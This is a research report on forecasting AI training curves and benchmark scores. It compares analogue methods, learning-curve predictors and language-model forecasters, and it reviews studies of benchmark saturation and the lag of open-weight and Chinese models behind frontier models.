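One method is an ordinary analogue forecast. It finds the five past runs whose early curves are most similar in shape, and averages how much each one later changed relative to its value at the 20% mark. The table compares its skill on pretraining and fine-tuning with that of two other methods that use the library. One applies the average later change of all the runs, and the other is NCPL, a network trained on past runs' settings and curves.

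| Runs left out of the library | Five nearest runs | Average of all runs | NCPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the run being forecast | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Its whole sweep | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Everything from its source | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

A sweep is a set of runs that differ only in settings such as the learning rate or random seed. Analogues beat every other method in the main comparison when the library included runs from the same sweep as the run being forecast. Otherwise they did worse than LC-PFN, which scored 0.62 without learning from any real runs. When the library had no runs from the same source, forecasts from the five curves closest in shape were less accurate than the average of all the curves.

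The middle row somewhat exaggerates the drop. For one group of 100 fine-tuning runs, leaving out the sweep cut the relevant library from 71 runs to two. NCPL's fall from 0.79 to 0.28 is also partly chance. Its skill rose back to 0.46 when Zhao and colleagues removed even more runs, and they attribute most of that rise to randomness in training the network. Averaging out some of the randomness changes the two lower scores to 0.37 and 0.39, still only about half of 0.79. A backtest on benchmarks could be too optimistic for the same reason if its library included an older version of the benchmark being forecast.

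Zhao and colleagues also tested forecasts from 11 language models, giving them each run's settings, description and code as well as its early curve. On pretraining and fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65, slightly above LC-PFN. Some of these public runs might have been in the models' training data, but both models also beat LC-PFN on 129 runs created after the test was fixed, most of them smooth pretraining curves. Both scored 0.74 on these runs, and LC-PFN scored 0.64. A much simpler method, which averages hundreds of decision trees fitted to past runs, scored 0.76.

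### Adding related runs

The researchers then gave GPT-5.6 Sol access to a library of 1,726 past runs. For each of 125 new runs, a search found the three past runs with the most similar settings, excluding runs from the same sweep, and added their complete curves to the prompt. This reduced the model's error by 39%. The reduction was 29% with a random quarter of the library, 9% with 86 runs and 10% with 17 runs, though the last two could be due to chance.

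Three randomly chosen runs cut the error by only 3%, so the choice of runs mattered. Searching by the shape of the early curve cut the error by 38%, about as much as searching by settings. Using one neighbour instead of three cut it by only 25%, while using five made little difference.

A larger library helped because it contained closer matches, as the theory predicts, but these usually came from the new run's own project. That project supplied 20% of the retrieved runs with the smallest library and 93% with the full library. Using related runs also made between 11% and 16% of the forecasts more than twice as inaccurate, and excluding neighbours below a similarity threshold didn't prevent this.

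Zhao and colleagues gave the same three neighbours to two other methods. The simpler one, a numerical transfer, averages how much the neighbours' losses changed after the 20% mark and adds that average to the new run's latest loss. The other, FT-PFN, also received the settings of all four runs.

| Method | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical transfer from three neighbours | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
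| GPT-5.6 Sol without neighbours | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with three neighbours | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| FT-PFN without neighbours | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| FT-PFN with three neighbours | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

On pretraining, copying the neighbours' changes was slightly better than asking GPT-5.6 Sol without any neighbours. It did badly on fine-tuning, possibly because a fine-tuning loss drops each time the model starts another pass through its data, so a neighbour that made a different number of passes is a poor guide. Unlike the numerical transfer, FT-PFN and GPT-5.6 Sol could account for differences in settings. A benchmark forecaster might likewise do better by adjusting each analogue for known differences, such as the benchmark's difficulty, than by averaging the successors without adjustment.

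### Noisy rewards, sparse logs and failing runs

Reinforcement learning runs were much harder to forecast. Claude Opus 5 had the highest skill, 0.43, while LC-PFN scored 0.13 and the analogue forecast scored −0.06, slightly worse than persistence. During the first 20% of a run, rewards can fluctuate as much as they rise, which makes the trend hard to see. Some forecasters were also too optimistic. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.15 because it kept predicting improvement that didn't happen.

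A larger library didn't necessarily improve forecasts. When Zhao and colleagues enlarged the library for their 9-billion-parameter forecasting model from 918 runs to 8,727, the model's skill at forecasting rewards fell from −0.08 to −0.64. Most of the added runs were pretraining runs, which were the wrong kind for forecasting rewards.

On runs posted on Hugging Face, Claude Opus 5's skill was 0.31, LC-PFN's was 0.07 and NCPL's was −0.17. Sparse records seem to be the main reason these scores were low. Each early value given to a forecaster was an average over 2% of the run, typically based on seven measurements, compared with 59 in the better-documented runs. When the researchers thinned the better records to the same density and added similar noise, even the best smooth curve chosen in hindsight fitted them much less well. This drop accounted for 95% of the gap in curve fit between the two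 groups. A benchmark history with one score per quarter is far sparser than the records in either group.

No method reliably predicted which runs would fail, whether through a collapse in reward or a jump in loss that never recovered, or in some other way. The researchers compared 100 failed runs with 200 healthy ones. When the failure was only 2% of the planned training away, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At 10% away, this fell to 67% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 61% for Claude Opus 5. LC-PFN and NCPL did no better than guessing.

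A more realistic test allowed each method to stop about one in five healthy runs by mistake. The best method caught 41% of the failures. This comparison excludes a rule based on the same measurement that the researchers had used to label many of those failures.

A similar or even better start can be misleading. In a controlled experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models for 500 steps and showed forecasters the first 100. In some runs, they stopped updating the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) from step 150 onward. In others, they paused those updates from step 50 to step 150. The first group was ahead at step 100, but in all 18 pairs the run from the second group finished with the lower loss.

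GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 always chose the wrong run when they saw only the curves, and always chose the right one when they also read a description of the change. A benchmark forecaster is in the same position when a developer has changed its training method but hasn't yet released the resulting model.

### Research agents and staircase curves

The experiment closest to forecasting a frontier score used AI research agents. Each agent repeatedly edits a solution to a task, such as making a program faster, and receives a score for each attempt. Its best score so far never falls, stays flat for long stretches and sometimes jumps, so the curve looks like a staircase. Zhao and colleagues collected these curves from public records and asked forecasters to predict the rest of a run after seeing the first 5% to 20%.

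No method beat persistence overall on single runs. Across 47 test tasks from eight sources, Claude Opus 5's skill was −0.05, LC-PFN's was −0.08 and GPT-5.6 Sol's was −0.11. All three margins of error included zero. The language models had positive skill on two sources, between 0.25 and 0.44, but in one of them the researchers could measure how far along a run was only after it had ended. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the task description and settings raised its error by 27%.

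Even these results overstate the forecasts' skill, because they exclude more than 100 cases in which the best score never rose again. The skill score can't be computed for those cases because it divides by the error of persistence, which is zero. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted a noticeable improvement in 81% of these cases and Claude Opus 5 in 85%, compared with 25% for LC-PFN.

An agent's best score is hard to forecast because it rises only when the agent finds a better solution, and the flat stretches in between give little sign of when the next jump will come or how big it will be. Training loss, by contrast, falls through many small updates. The language models usually saw every attempt, including the failed ones, but this didn't help enough. Their skill was also close to zero when they predicted the scores of individual attempts instead of the best score so far.

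Averaging analogues makes the problem worse. Suppose the best score is 40%, and three equally good analogues were once at 40% too. By the next quarter, one had jumped to 60% and the other two hadn't moved. The average forecast is about 47%, a score none of them had. If the new series has the same one-in-three chance of jumping to 60% and otherwise stays at 40%, that forecast will be wrong by 8.9 points on average, while a persistence forecast of 40% will be wrong by only 6.7, even though the odds from the library were exactly right. Reporting the odds instead of the average, as the Kaplan–Meier method does, avoids this problem.

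Forecasts were better when Zhao and colleagues showed forecasters the first 20% of several runs of the same task together. In their test of 100 tasks and 2,037 runs, forecasters predicted the median and best scores that each task's runs would reach. The researchers also ranked the tasks by the improvement each method predicted and compared this ranking with the actual improvement. In the last two columns of the table, 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

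| Method | Skill, median score | Skill, best score | Ranking by gain in median | Ranking by gain in best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Statistical formula using the scores so far | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Decision trees trained on other tasks | −0.11 | −0.51 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

The language models were no better than a statistical formula at predicting the median score, but they were better at identifying which tasks had the most left to gain. With several runs, a forecaster can see whether most are still improving or have stopped at about the same level. GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking score rose from 0.42 with two runs per task to 0.63 with eight. The model relied on the curves. Its ranking was useless without them, and giving it the description of a different task made little difference. The decision trees,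 which learned from a library of other tasks, were poor at predicting scores but fairly good at ranking. When forecasters saw only the first 10% of the runs, the trees ranked the tasks as well as Claude Opus 5 did.

The columns for the best score are more relevant to forecasting a frontier score. In those columns, no method clearly beat persistence at predicting the score, and the rankings were only moderately accurate. Forecasters also had the advantage of knowing that 20% of each agent's fixed budget had been used, whereas nobody knows what fraction of a benchmark's history has passed. Someone with several developers' scores on many benchmarks might still be able to rank the benchmarks by how much room for improvement is left, even if they couldn't predict when the next record would come.

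## How alike the score histories of past benchmarks are

Researchers have sorted the score histories of past benchmarks into types, fitted curves to them and pooled them in a statistical model. The histories share some broad features, but not enough to predict precisely when a model will reach a given score.

### Three types of trajectory

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, studied the largest collection. They took 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published results. To compare shapes, they kept only trajectories with at least five record scores over at least a year. That left 1,079 trajectories from 654 benchmarks, because some benchmarks have more than one metric. A clustering algorithm sorted them into three groups:

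- 460 (43%) grew continuously.
- 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off.
- 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat and then rose sharply.

Scores on some past benchmarks may have levelled off only because researchers lost interest. A forecaster who used one of these benchmarks as an analogue could wrongly predict a plateau on a benchmark that every major company is trying to beat.

The groups are also easier to recognise afterwards than at the time. Ott and colleagues measured each new record as a share of the benchmark's whole rise:

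rᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (M − A)

Rᵢ is the new record, Rᵢ₋₁ the one before it, A the first result and M the last. Nobody knows M while scores are still rising. If the first result is 40%, a step to 50% is a third of the whole rise when scores end at 70%, but a sixth when they end at 100%. If scores then stay at 50% for a year, the benchmark may have levelled off early or be about to jump to 95%. Judging only by the sizes of the two groups, the chance of a later jump would be about two in five.

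Ott and colleagues concluded that gains on specific tasks usually followed no clear pattern and were prone to unexpected bursts. In language processing, large gains clustered around 2018 and 2019, so there was probably a common cause for many of the bursts.

Some bursts may only reflect missing data. If a database misses three small records in a row and includes the fourth, a steady climb will look like a plateau followed by a jump. To check for gaps, the researchers read 365 papers that introduced or cited 20 of the database's datasets, and estimated that the database held about a third of all record results. Only 14 of those papers contained a record, so the true share could be from about 20% to 54%.

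### Saturated is not the same as dated

The 2026 study of 60 language-model benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation with an index. It compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, on a test of n questions:

- SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )
- S = exp( −((s₁ − s₅) / SE)² )

SE estimates how much of the gap could be noise. Akhtar and colleagues divided by √n instead of the usual n so that a few very large tests wouldn't dominate. The index S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. SE is 3.4 points, so S is 0.92.

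Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. The index can be high even when scores aren't near a ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, had an index of 0.99 although its top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues consider it only stagnated, and they cite the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI as a case where a breakthrough ended the stagnation. A forecaster should therefore not treat all 29 as examples of how a benchmark's history ends.

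The index was high for 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and for 55% of those more than five years old. That difference was not statistically significant, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the features together. Time since release is still a poor basis for aligning score histories, because nearly half of the youngest benchmarks were already saturated and nearly half of the oldest were not.

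The other consistent predictor was test size. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a lower index for the same scores. If the best model scores 87.5% and the fifth-best 82.5%, the index is 0.91 on a test of 100 questions and 0.37 on a test of 10,000.

Several design features made no reliable difference:

- keeping the test questions private
- asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice
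- writing questions without a template
- covering several languages, once the researchers allowed for the younger age of multilingual benchmarks

Citations made no reliable difference either, after adjustment for age. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer, but they also differed in age from the others. The result for private questions is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks had them. Still, these findings give forecasters little reason to expect better analogues from past benchmarks of the same design.

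Given one saturated benchmark and one unsaturated one, the statistical model would rank the saturated one higher about 98% of the time. That figure appears to come from the same 60 benchmarks that the researchers used to fit the model, so it may be too optimistic for new ones. The study also captured each benchmark at only one moment, so its data don't distinguish a benchmark that saturated in eight months from one that took five years. The model therefore can't predict when a new test will reach 90%, though it can help a company decide which tests to retire.

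*Benchmark Health Index* (2026), another system for rating benchmarks, does project the average score, but only 30 days ahead. Because even such short projections are uncertain, the result counts for just 20% of a benchmark's rating for resistance to saturation.

### Fitting curves to frontier scores

If every benchmark followed the same kind of curve, a forecaster would need far fewer histories. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks and published curve fits for the frontier scores on five of the benchmarks. He compared a straight line with two S-shaped curves, the logistic and the Gompertz. The logistic rises fastest halfway between its floor and ceiling, while the Gompertz rises fastest about 37% of the way up and then slows more gradually.

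The table shows each curve's AIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower is better, and a difference of less than about 2 means little.

| Benchmark | Data points | Logistic | Gompertz | Line | Best fit | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | Logistic | 94% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | Line | None |
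| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | Line | None |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | Gompertz | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | Logistic | 92% |

The histories appear to differ in shape as well as in speed and ceiling, and each extra difference greatly increases the number of histories needed for a close match. But the difference in shape is clear only for MATH, which a line fits much better than an S-curve, and GPQA Diamond, which an S-curve fits much better. The gap between the two S-curves is no larger than 1.3 on any benchmark, and HumanEval's fitted ceiling of 104% is impossible.

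Even the clear results depend on very few points. Each S-curve has four parameters, and a common small-sample correction penalises them heavily when there are only seven to ten points to fit. With that correction, the straight line scores better than the S-curves on at least four of the five benchmarks. This reflects having too few points to identify the curve rather than linear progress, since a line will eventually pass 100%. These fits therefore can't settle whether benchmark histories have a common shape.

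The five benchmarks clearly share the models tested on them. Among 19 models with scores on all five, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, and still accounted for 77% after Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend over time. The scores also seem to have become less closely related. The figure was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% for those from the following six months, although each group had only seven models.

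### Dating GPQA Diamond from MMLU

MMLU and GPQA Diamond can be used to test analogue forecasting with real dates. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing earns 25%, as it does on MMLU. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out in November 2023. Suppose a forecaster had then used MMLU as the only analogue.

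The top MMLU score took 30 months to rise from 43.9%, set by GPT-3 when the test appeared in September 2020, to 86.4%, set by GPT-4 in March 2023. Applying the same timing to GPQA Diamond, which appeared in November 2023, would have given a forecast of about 86% for its top score in May 2026.

It got there six to ten months earlier than predicted. Akhtar and colleagues list a score of 87.7% for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, 20 months after the benchmark. *VeRA* (2026), which averaged five runs for each of 16 models but did not test Grok 4, reports 86.4% for GPT-5.1. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) dates GPT-5.1's release to 12 November 2025, 24 months after the benchmark. The predicted wait was 25% to 50% too long.

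The exact month of the crossing isn't very meaningful. GPT-5 scored 85.4% in Akhtar and colleagues' list but 81.9% in *VeRA*. A score near 86% on 198 questions also has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

The forecast also depends on choices that a forecaster could reasonably have made differently:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Count from each benchmark's publication | May 2026 |
| Count from the release of the first model in each climb | January 2026 |
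| Match speed on the logit scale, with a ceiling of 100% for GPQA Diamond | March 2026 |
| Match speed on the logit scale, with a ceiling of 92% | October 2026 |

The second method counts from GPT-3's release in May 2020 and GPT-4's in March 2023. The last two methods correct for guessing, use MMLU's ceiling of about 93%, and allow for GPQA Diamond's lower starting score. The 92% ceiling comes from Krakauer's fit, and nobody could have known it in 2023. The four dates span nine months, and all are too late.

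The starting score is also open to question. Lee gives GPT-3's score as the best result in 2020, but *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, reports that UnifiedQA, a model trained on other question-answering datasets, scored higher, at 48.9%. If the forecaster had used that score, MMLU would have started ten points above GPQA Diamond, and matching speeds would have given an even later forecast.

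Part of the error came from a change in pace. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast of general capability made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed. A forecaster in November 2023 also had only one GPQA Diamond score, so there was no trajectory to compare, and a single analogue gives no range of dates. This example uses one pair of benchmarks, chosen with both histories already known, so it shows how such a forecast can go wrong but not how large the error usually is.

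### A pattern borrowed from speedrunning

Another way to use a library of score histories is to estimate one pattern from all of them instead of searching for the closest few. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) looked for such a pattern in speedrunning, where players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. Their data covered 1,731 world records in 25 categories, each with at least 50 records. Their longest machine-learning series had 14 records.

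In speedrunning, successive records tend to bring smaller and smaller improvements, and the typical size follows a power of the number of records so far. Erdil and Sevilla, who worked at Epoch AI, applied the same idea to machine-learning benchmarks:

log( ℓ(Rₜ) − ℓ(Rₜ₊₁) ) = α + β·log t + ε

Rₜ is the error rate of the t-th record, and ℓ is the logit. α sets the size of the first improvement, β sets how quickly improvements shrink, and ε is random variation. This is a random-effects model, so each benchmark has its own α, but the model treats all the αs as draws from one bell curve. The fewer records a benchmark has, the more the model pulls its estimated α toward the average.

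On average, α was −1.545 and β was −0.573. Suppose the fourth record on a typical benchmark is 60% accuracy. The expected improvement is e^(−1.545) × 4^(−0.573), or about 0.096 on the logit scale, which puts the fifth record at about 62%. The model's 95% range for the fifth record is wide, from just over 60% to about 75%.

Erdil and Sevilla tested the model on 254 benchmarks with at least four record results. For each benchmark, they left out the last improvement, fitted the model to the earlier ones and predicted the one left out. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement (a skill score of 0.37). On a measure that gives large misses more weight, the errors were 16.9% and 24.0% (a skill score of 0.30). A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well.

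That baseline is too easy to beat, because the test included only cases where a new record occurred. A better baseline would be the average of a benchmark's own recent improvements, but the series were too short to estimate that average well.

The speedrunning data allowed fairer comparisons. When Erdil and Sevilla fitted the pooled model to only the first three records in each category, its error on later records was 3.29%, compared with 3.54% for models that used only each category's own history. Those models had the higher error even though they could use every record up to the one they were predicting. When the pooled model was fitted to the first 30 records, its advantage disappeared. The early advantage is encouraging for benchmark forecasting, since a new benchmark has few scores of its own and so has the most to gain from the histories of others.

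The machine-learning model predicts how large the next record will be, but not when it will come. For speedrunning, Erdil and Sevilla added a second model that predicts the time between records. Together, the two models predicted the record eight weeks ahead with an error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for a forecast of no change, which gives a skill score of about 0.21. But they used the timing model only once a category had at least 15 records, more than any of their machine-learning benchmarks had.

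If people made random attempts at a constant rate, each wait for a new record would be about 2.7 times as long as the last, because a better record is harder to beat. In both speedrunning and machine learning, the waits stayed roughly constant or lengthened slowly, so this simple theory doesn't predict when new records will come. Attempts may be getting more frequent. If so, a forecaster would have to predict future effort as well as future scores.

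Erdil and Sevilla's data ended in November 2021. Improvements were shrinking slowly, which suggested to them that benchmarks were far from saturation. By 2026, nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' study were saturated or stagnated. The two studies used different benchmarks, so the later result doesn't refute Erdil and Sevilla's model. But their model doesn't include dates, so it couldn't have shown how quickly the remaining room for improvement would disappear.

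### The benchmarks that drop out

All these libraries leave out most benchmarks. Of Ott and colleagues' 3,765 benchmarks, only 51% had results from three or more dates, and 17% had trajectories long enough for the shape analysis. Akhtar and colleagues' five-report rule also excludes little-used benchmarks.

These rules remove histories at both extremes. A benchmark that one model takes from 20% to 95% in a single step will never have five records. The same is true of benchmarks that are too hard for anyone to make progress on or too obscure for anyone to try. The histories that remain are gradual climbs, which make progress look smoother than it was.

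Suppose ten benchmarks start at the same level. One model solves three of them within a year, four climb steadily and reach 90% in three years, and researchers abandon the other three. A library that requires a minimum number of records per benchmark may contain only the four steady climbs. Forecasts based on that library would put the chance of reaching 90% within a year at zero, although three of the ten did so, and the chance within three years at 100%, although only seven did.

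Popularity is also very uneven. Across all years, the top 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, and the top 5% of computer vision datasets appeared in as many as the other 95%. When Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones, 35% of the popular ones had their own leaderboard and none of the unpopular ones did. Half of the popular ones had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with 20% of the unpopular ones.

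This bias matters less for a new benchmark that every major developer already reports, because past benchmarks that attracted years of effort are reasonable analogues for it. But a long-range forecast would be most useful on the day a benchmark comes out, when nobody knows whether developers will adopt it. A better library would track every benchmark from its release, including those that people solved at once or abandoned.

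## Predicting models that follow the leaders with a lag

The simplest analogue forecast in AI uses the past path of the leading models as its whole library. If a group of developers usually reaches the leaders' scores several months late, a forecaster can expect it to reach today's leading score after about the same delay. If the leaders first reached score s on date T(s), and the usual delay is d, the followers should reach it on

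T(s) + d

Forecasters mainly apply this method to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and to Chinese models. Open-weight models trail closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls, and Chinese models trail American ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two lags are largely the same.

### How large the lags have been

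Epoch AI has measured the lags of open-weight and Chinese models on the ECI, its single scale for model capability. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models had been 3.5 months behind on average since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, which is well within that interval. It also found that Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest lag was between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the release of the first Chinese model to match it, in May 2024.

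These averages depend on what counts as catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so for its May 2026 estimate Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. A model that is probably worse can pass that test. When Epoch instead required the open model to have a higher estimated score, the lag rose from four months to six. In the Chinese comparison, Epoch treated scores within one point as equal.

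*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures on a different composite scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. The lag at launch was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo that December. The newest Chinese model in this list was therefore closer to the frontier at launch than the newest American one.

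The lag grows every day until the follower's next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch's daily averages include many such incomplete lags, because they measure how long ago the leaders passed the followers' best score as of each day. The full lag, from a leading model's release until a follower matches it, is at least as long as any daily figure in that period. Adding an average daily lag to a leader's release date therefore tends to give too early a date.

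### Three forecasts and what happened

The table shifts the dates of three leading scores later by seven months, the average lag for Chinese models, and separately by four to 14 months, the full range.

| Leading model | Forecast | Full range | When a Chinese model got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 16 April 2025 | 16 November 2025 | 16 August 2025 to 16 June 2026 | 1 December 2025 (within one point) or 27 January 2026 (higher) |
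| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 7 March 2026 | 7 December 2025 to 7 October 2026 | 31 March 2026 (within one point) or 20 April 2026 (higher) |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 January to 1 November 2027 | 4 November 2026 (about level, on Raschka's scale) |

OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 on the May 2026 version of the ECI. DeepSeek-V3.2 came close with 146.5, and Kimi K2.5 passed it with 148.2. The forecast was therefore two weeks early if DeepSeek-V3.2 counts as a match, and ten weeks early if only Kimi K2.5 does. The date of the match is debatable because DeepSeek-V3.2 was still more than two points behind o3 on the December 2025 version. The test is also unfair, because the seven-month average already includes most of the wait for a Chinese model to match o3.

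GPT-5 is a better test because no Chinese model had matched its score of 150 when the data behind the average ended. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus later reached 149.1, and Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6. The forecast was three to six weeks early, which made the predicted wait 10% to 17% too short. This error was smaller than the one from trying to date GPQA Diamond from MMLU.

The third forecast failed because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 two months before the earliest date in the range. Epoch's four-month lag for open-weight models would also have given a date that was too late, 1 January 2027. The change of scale may explain part of the error, but the range came from only three years of data and a few leading models, so there was little reason to treat it as a limit.

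### Why the lag differs between skills

In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a version of the ECI built for cyber skills. The closed frontier had passed that level between March, when GPT-5.4 scored 157, and April, when GPT-5.5 scored 162.

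That lag is much longer than the general lag of four months, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The four-month figure is an average over five months that counts near misses as matches, while the longer one is for a single date well after GLM-5.3's release. The model was already available by 21 August, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) discussed it, so its lag at launch was about two months shorter.

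The lag also varies within cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and matched a model released almost seven months earlier on the network attacks. In one attack of 32 steps, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. It also can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain such a long task. In 2025, the lag on AISI's tests was six to ten months.

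Lyptus Research found that open models lagged closed ones by 5.7 months on cyber tasks, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. The length of task that models could complete was also doubling every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as closed ones could. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on reasoning about furniture assembly.

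Followers don't try to catch up equally on everything, and a single index averages over such differences. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) explains that the leading US companies pay very high prices for new training environments, which are practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Companies further behind, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. This lets them keep up on skills for which they can buy an environment, especially if a popular index tests those skills. Lambert expects them to struggle more in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the training data is more private.

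Lambert also estimates that the focus of benchmarks shifts every 12 to 18 months. Cloutier and colleagues argue that measuring the gap with one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. A lag measured on last year's coding tests may not apply to the skills that matter next year.

Tuning to public tests can make the lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis from spring 2026, measured the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open model crossing the same one on 17 benchmarks. The thresholds were usually five percentage points apart. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on.

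Some of that difference may have other causes. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. Closed models may also have an unfair advantage on a few of the private tests, because OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath problems and the ARC-AGI questions had passed through companies' servers. Still, a forecaster who applied the general four-month lag to a skill like those in the private tests could predict its arrival four to six months too early.

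According to the same analysis, an average of completed lags leaves out gaps that are still open. Those will be the longest if the lag is growing. It may have been growing, since the gap widened after its low around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 reached several of o1-preview's scores after a lag of 4.3 months.

### What keeps the lag steady and what could change it

A lag forecast has a causal basis that most matches between benchmarks lack. The leaders' models directly help the followers, whereas progress on MMLU didn't cause progress on GPQA Diamond. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and distillation, which means training a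 model on another model's outputs. Each advance by the leaders gives followers something new to copy, which limits how far they fall behind, but copying alone can't put them ahead.

Followers have also needed much less computing power to reach the same score. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which xAI had released six and a half months before Kimi K2.5. Epoch's estimates imply that training Kimi K2.5 took about 1/86 as much computing power as training Grok 4, though the Grok 4 estimate is speculative.

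The two groups don't get better chips at the same pace, so better chips don't help to keep the lag steady. About 72% of the world's AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*). So far, copying and methods that need less computing power seem to have made up for much of that difference.

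tilmanr and Schaeffer think the more important question is what would happen if the leaders slowed down. If followers mostly copy, they would slow down too. If their progress is mostly homegrown, they would catch up. Past lags can't settle this, because the leaders have not slowed down for long enough to test it.

A forecaster also has to decide whether to assume the gap stays constant in months or in points. If followers are eight points behind and the leaders gain two points a month, the lag is four months. If the leaders' pace halves and the gap stays at eight points, the lag becomes eight months. A forecaster who kept using four months would then expect followers to reach the leaders' scores too early.

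Restrictions on copying and computing could lengthen the lag. In November 2026, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that new US limits on access to overseas data centres and stronger blocks on distillation by OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

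Longer intervals between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model launched as close to the frontier as before. If a model is 64 days behind at launch and no other follower releases a better one, the followers will be about eight months behind after six months and about 14 months after a year. The lags measured so far mostly predate the new restrictions, so a forecaster should probably allow for longer ones.

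The measured lag can be shorter than the real one because some models are never released or are released late. Epoch's index includes only models with enough public results, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Withholding a model also makes it harder for others to train on its outputs, which could lengthen the real lag without lengthening the measured one.

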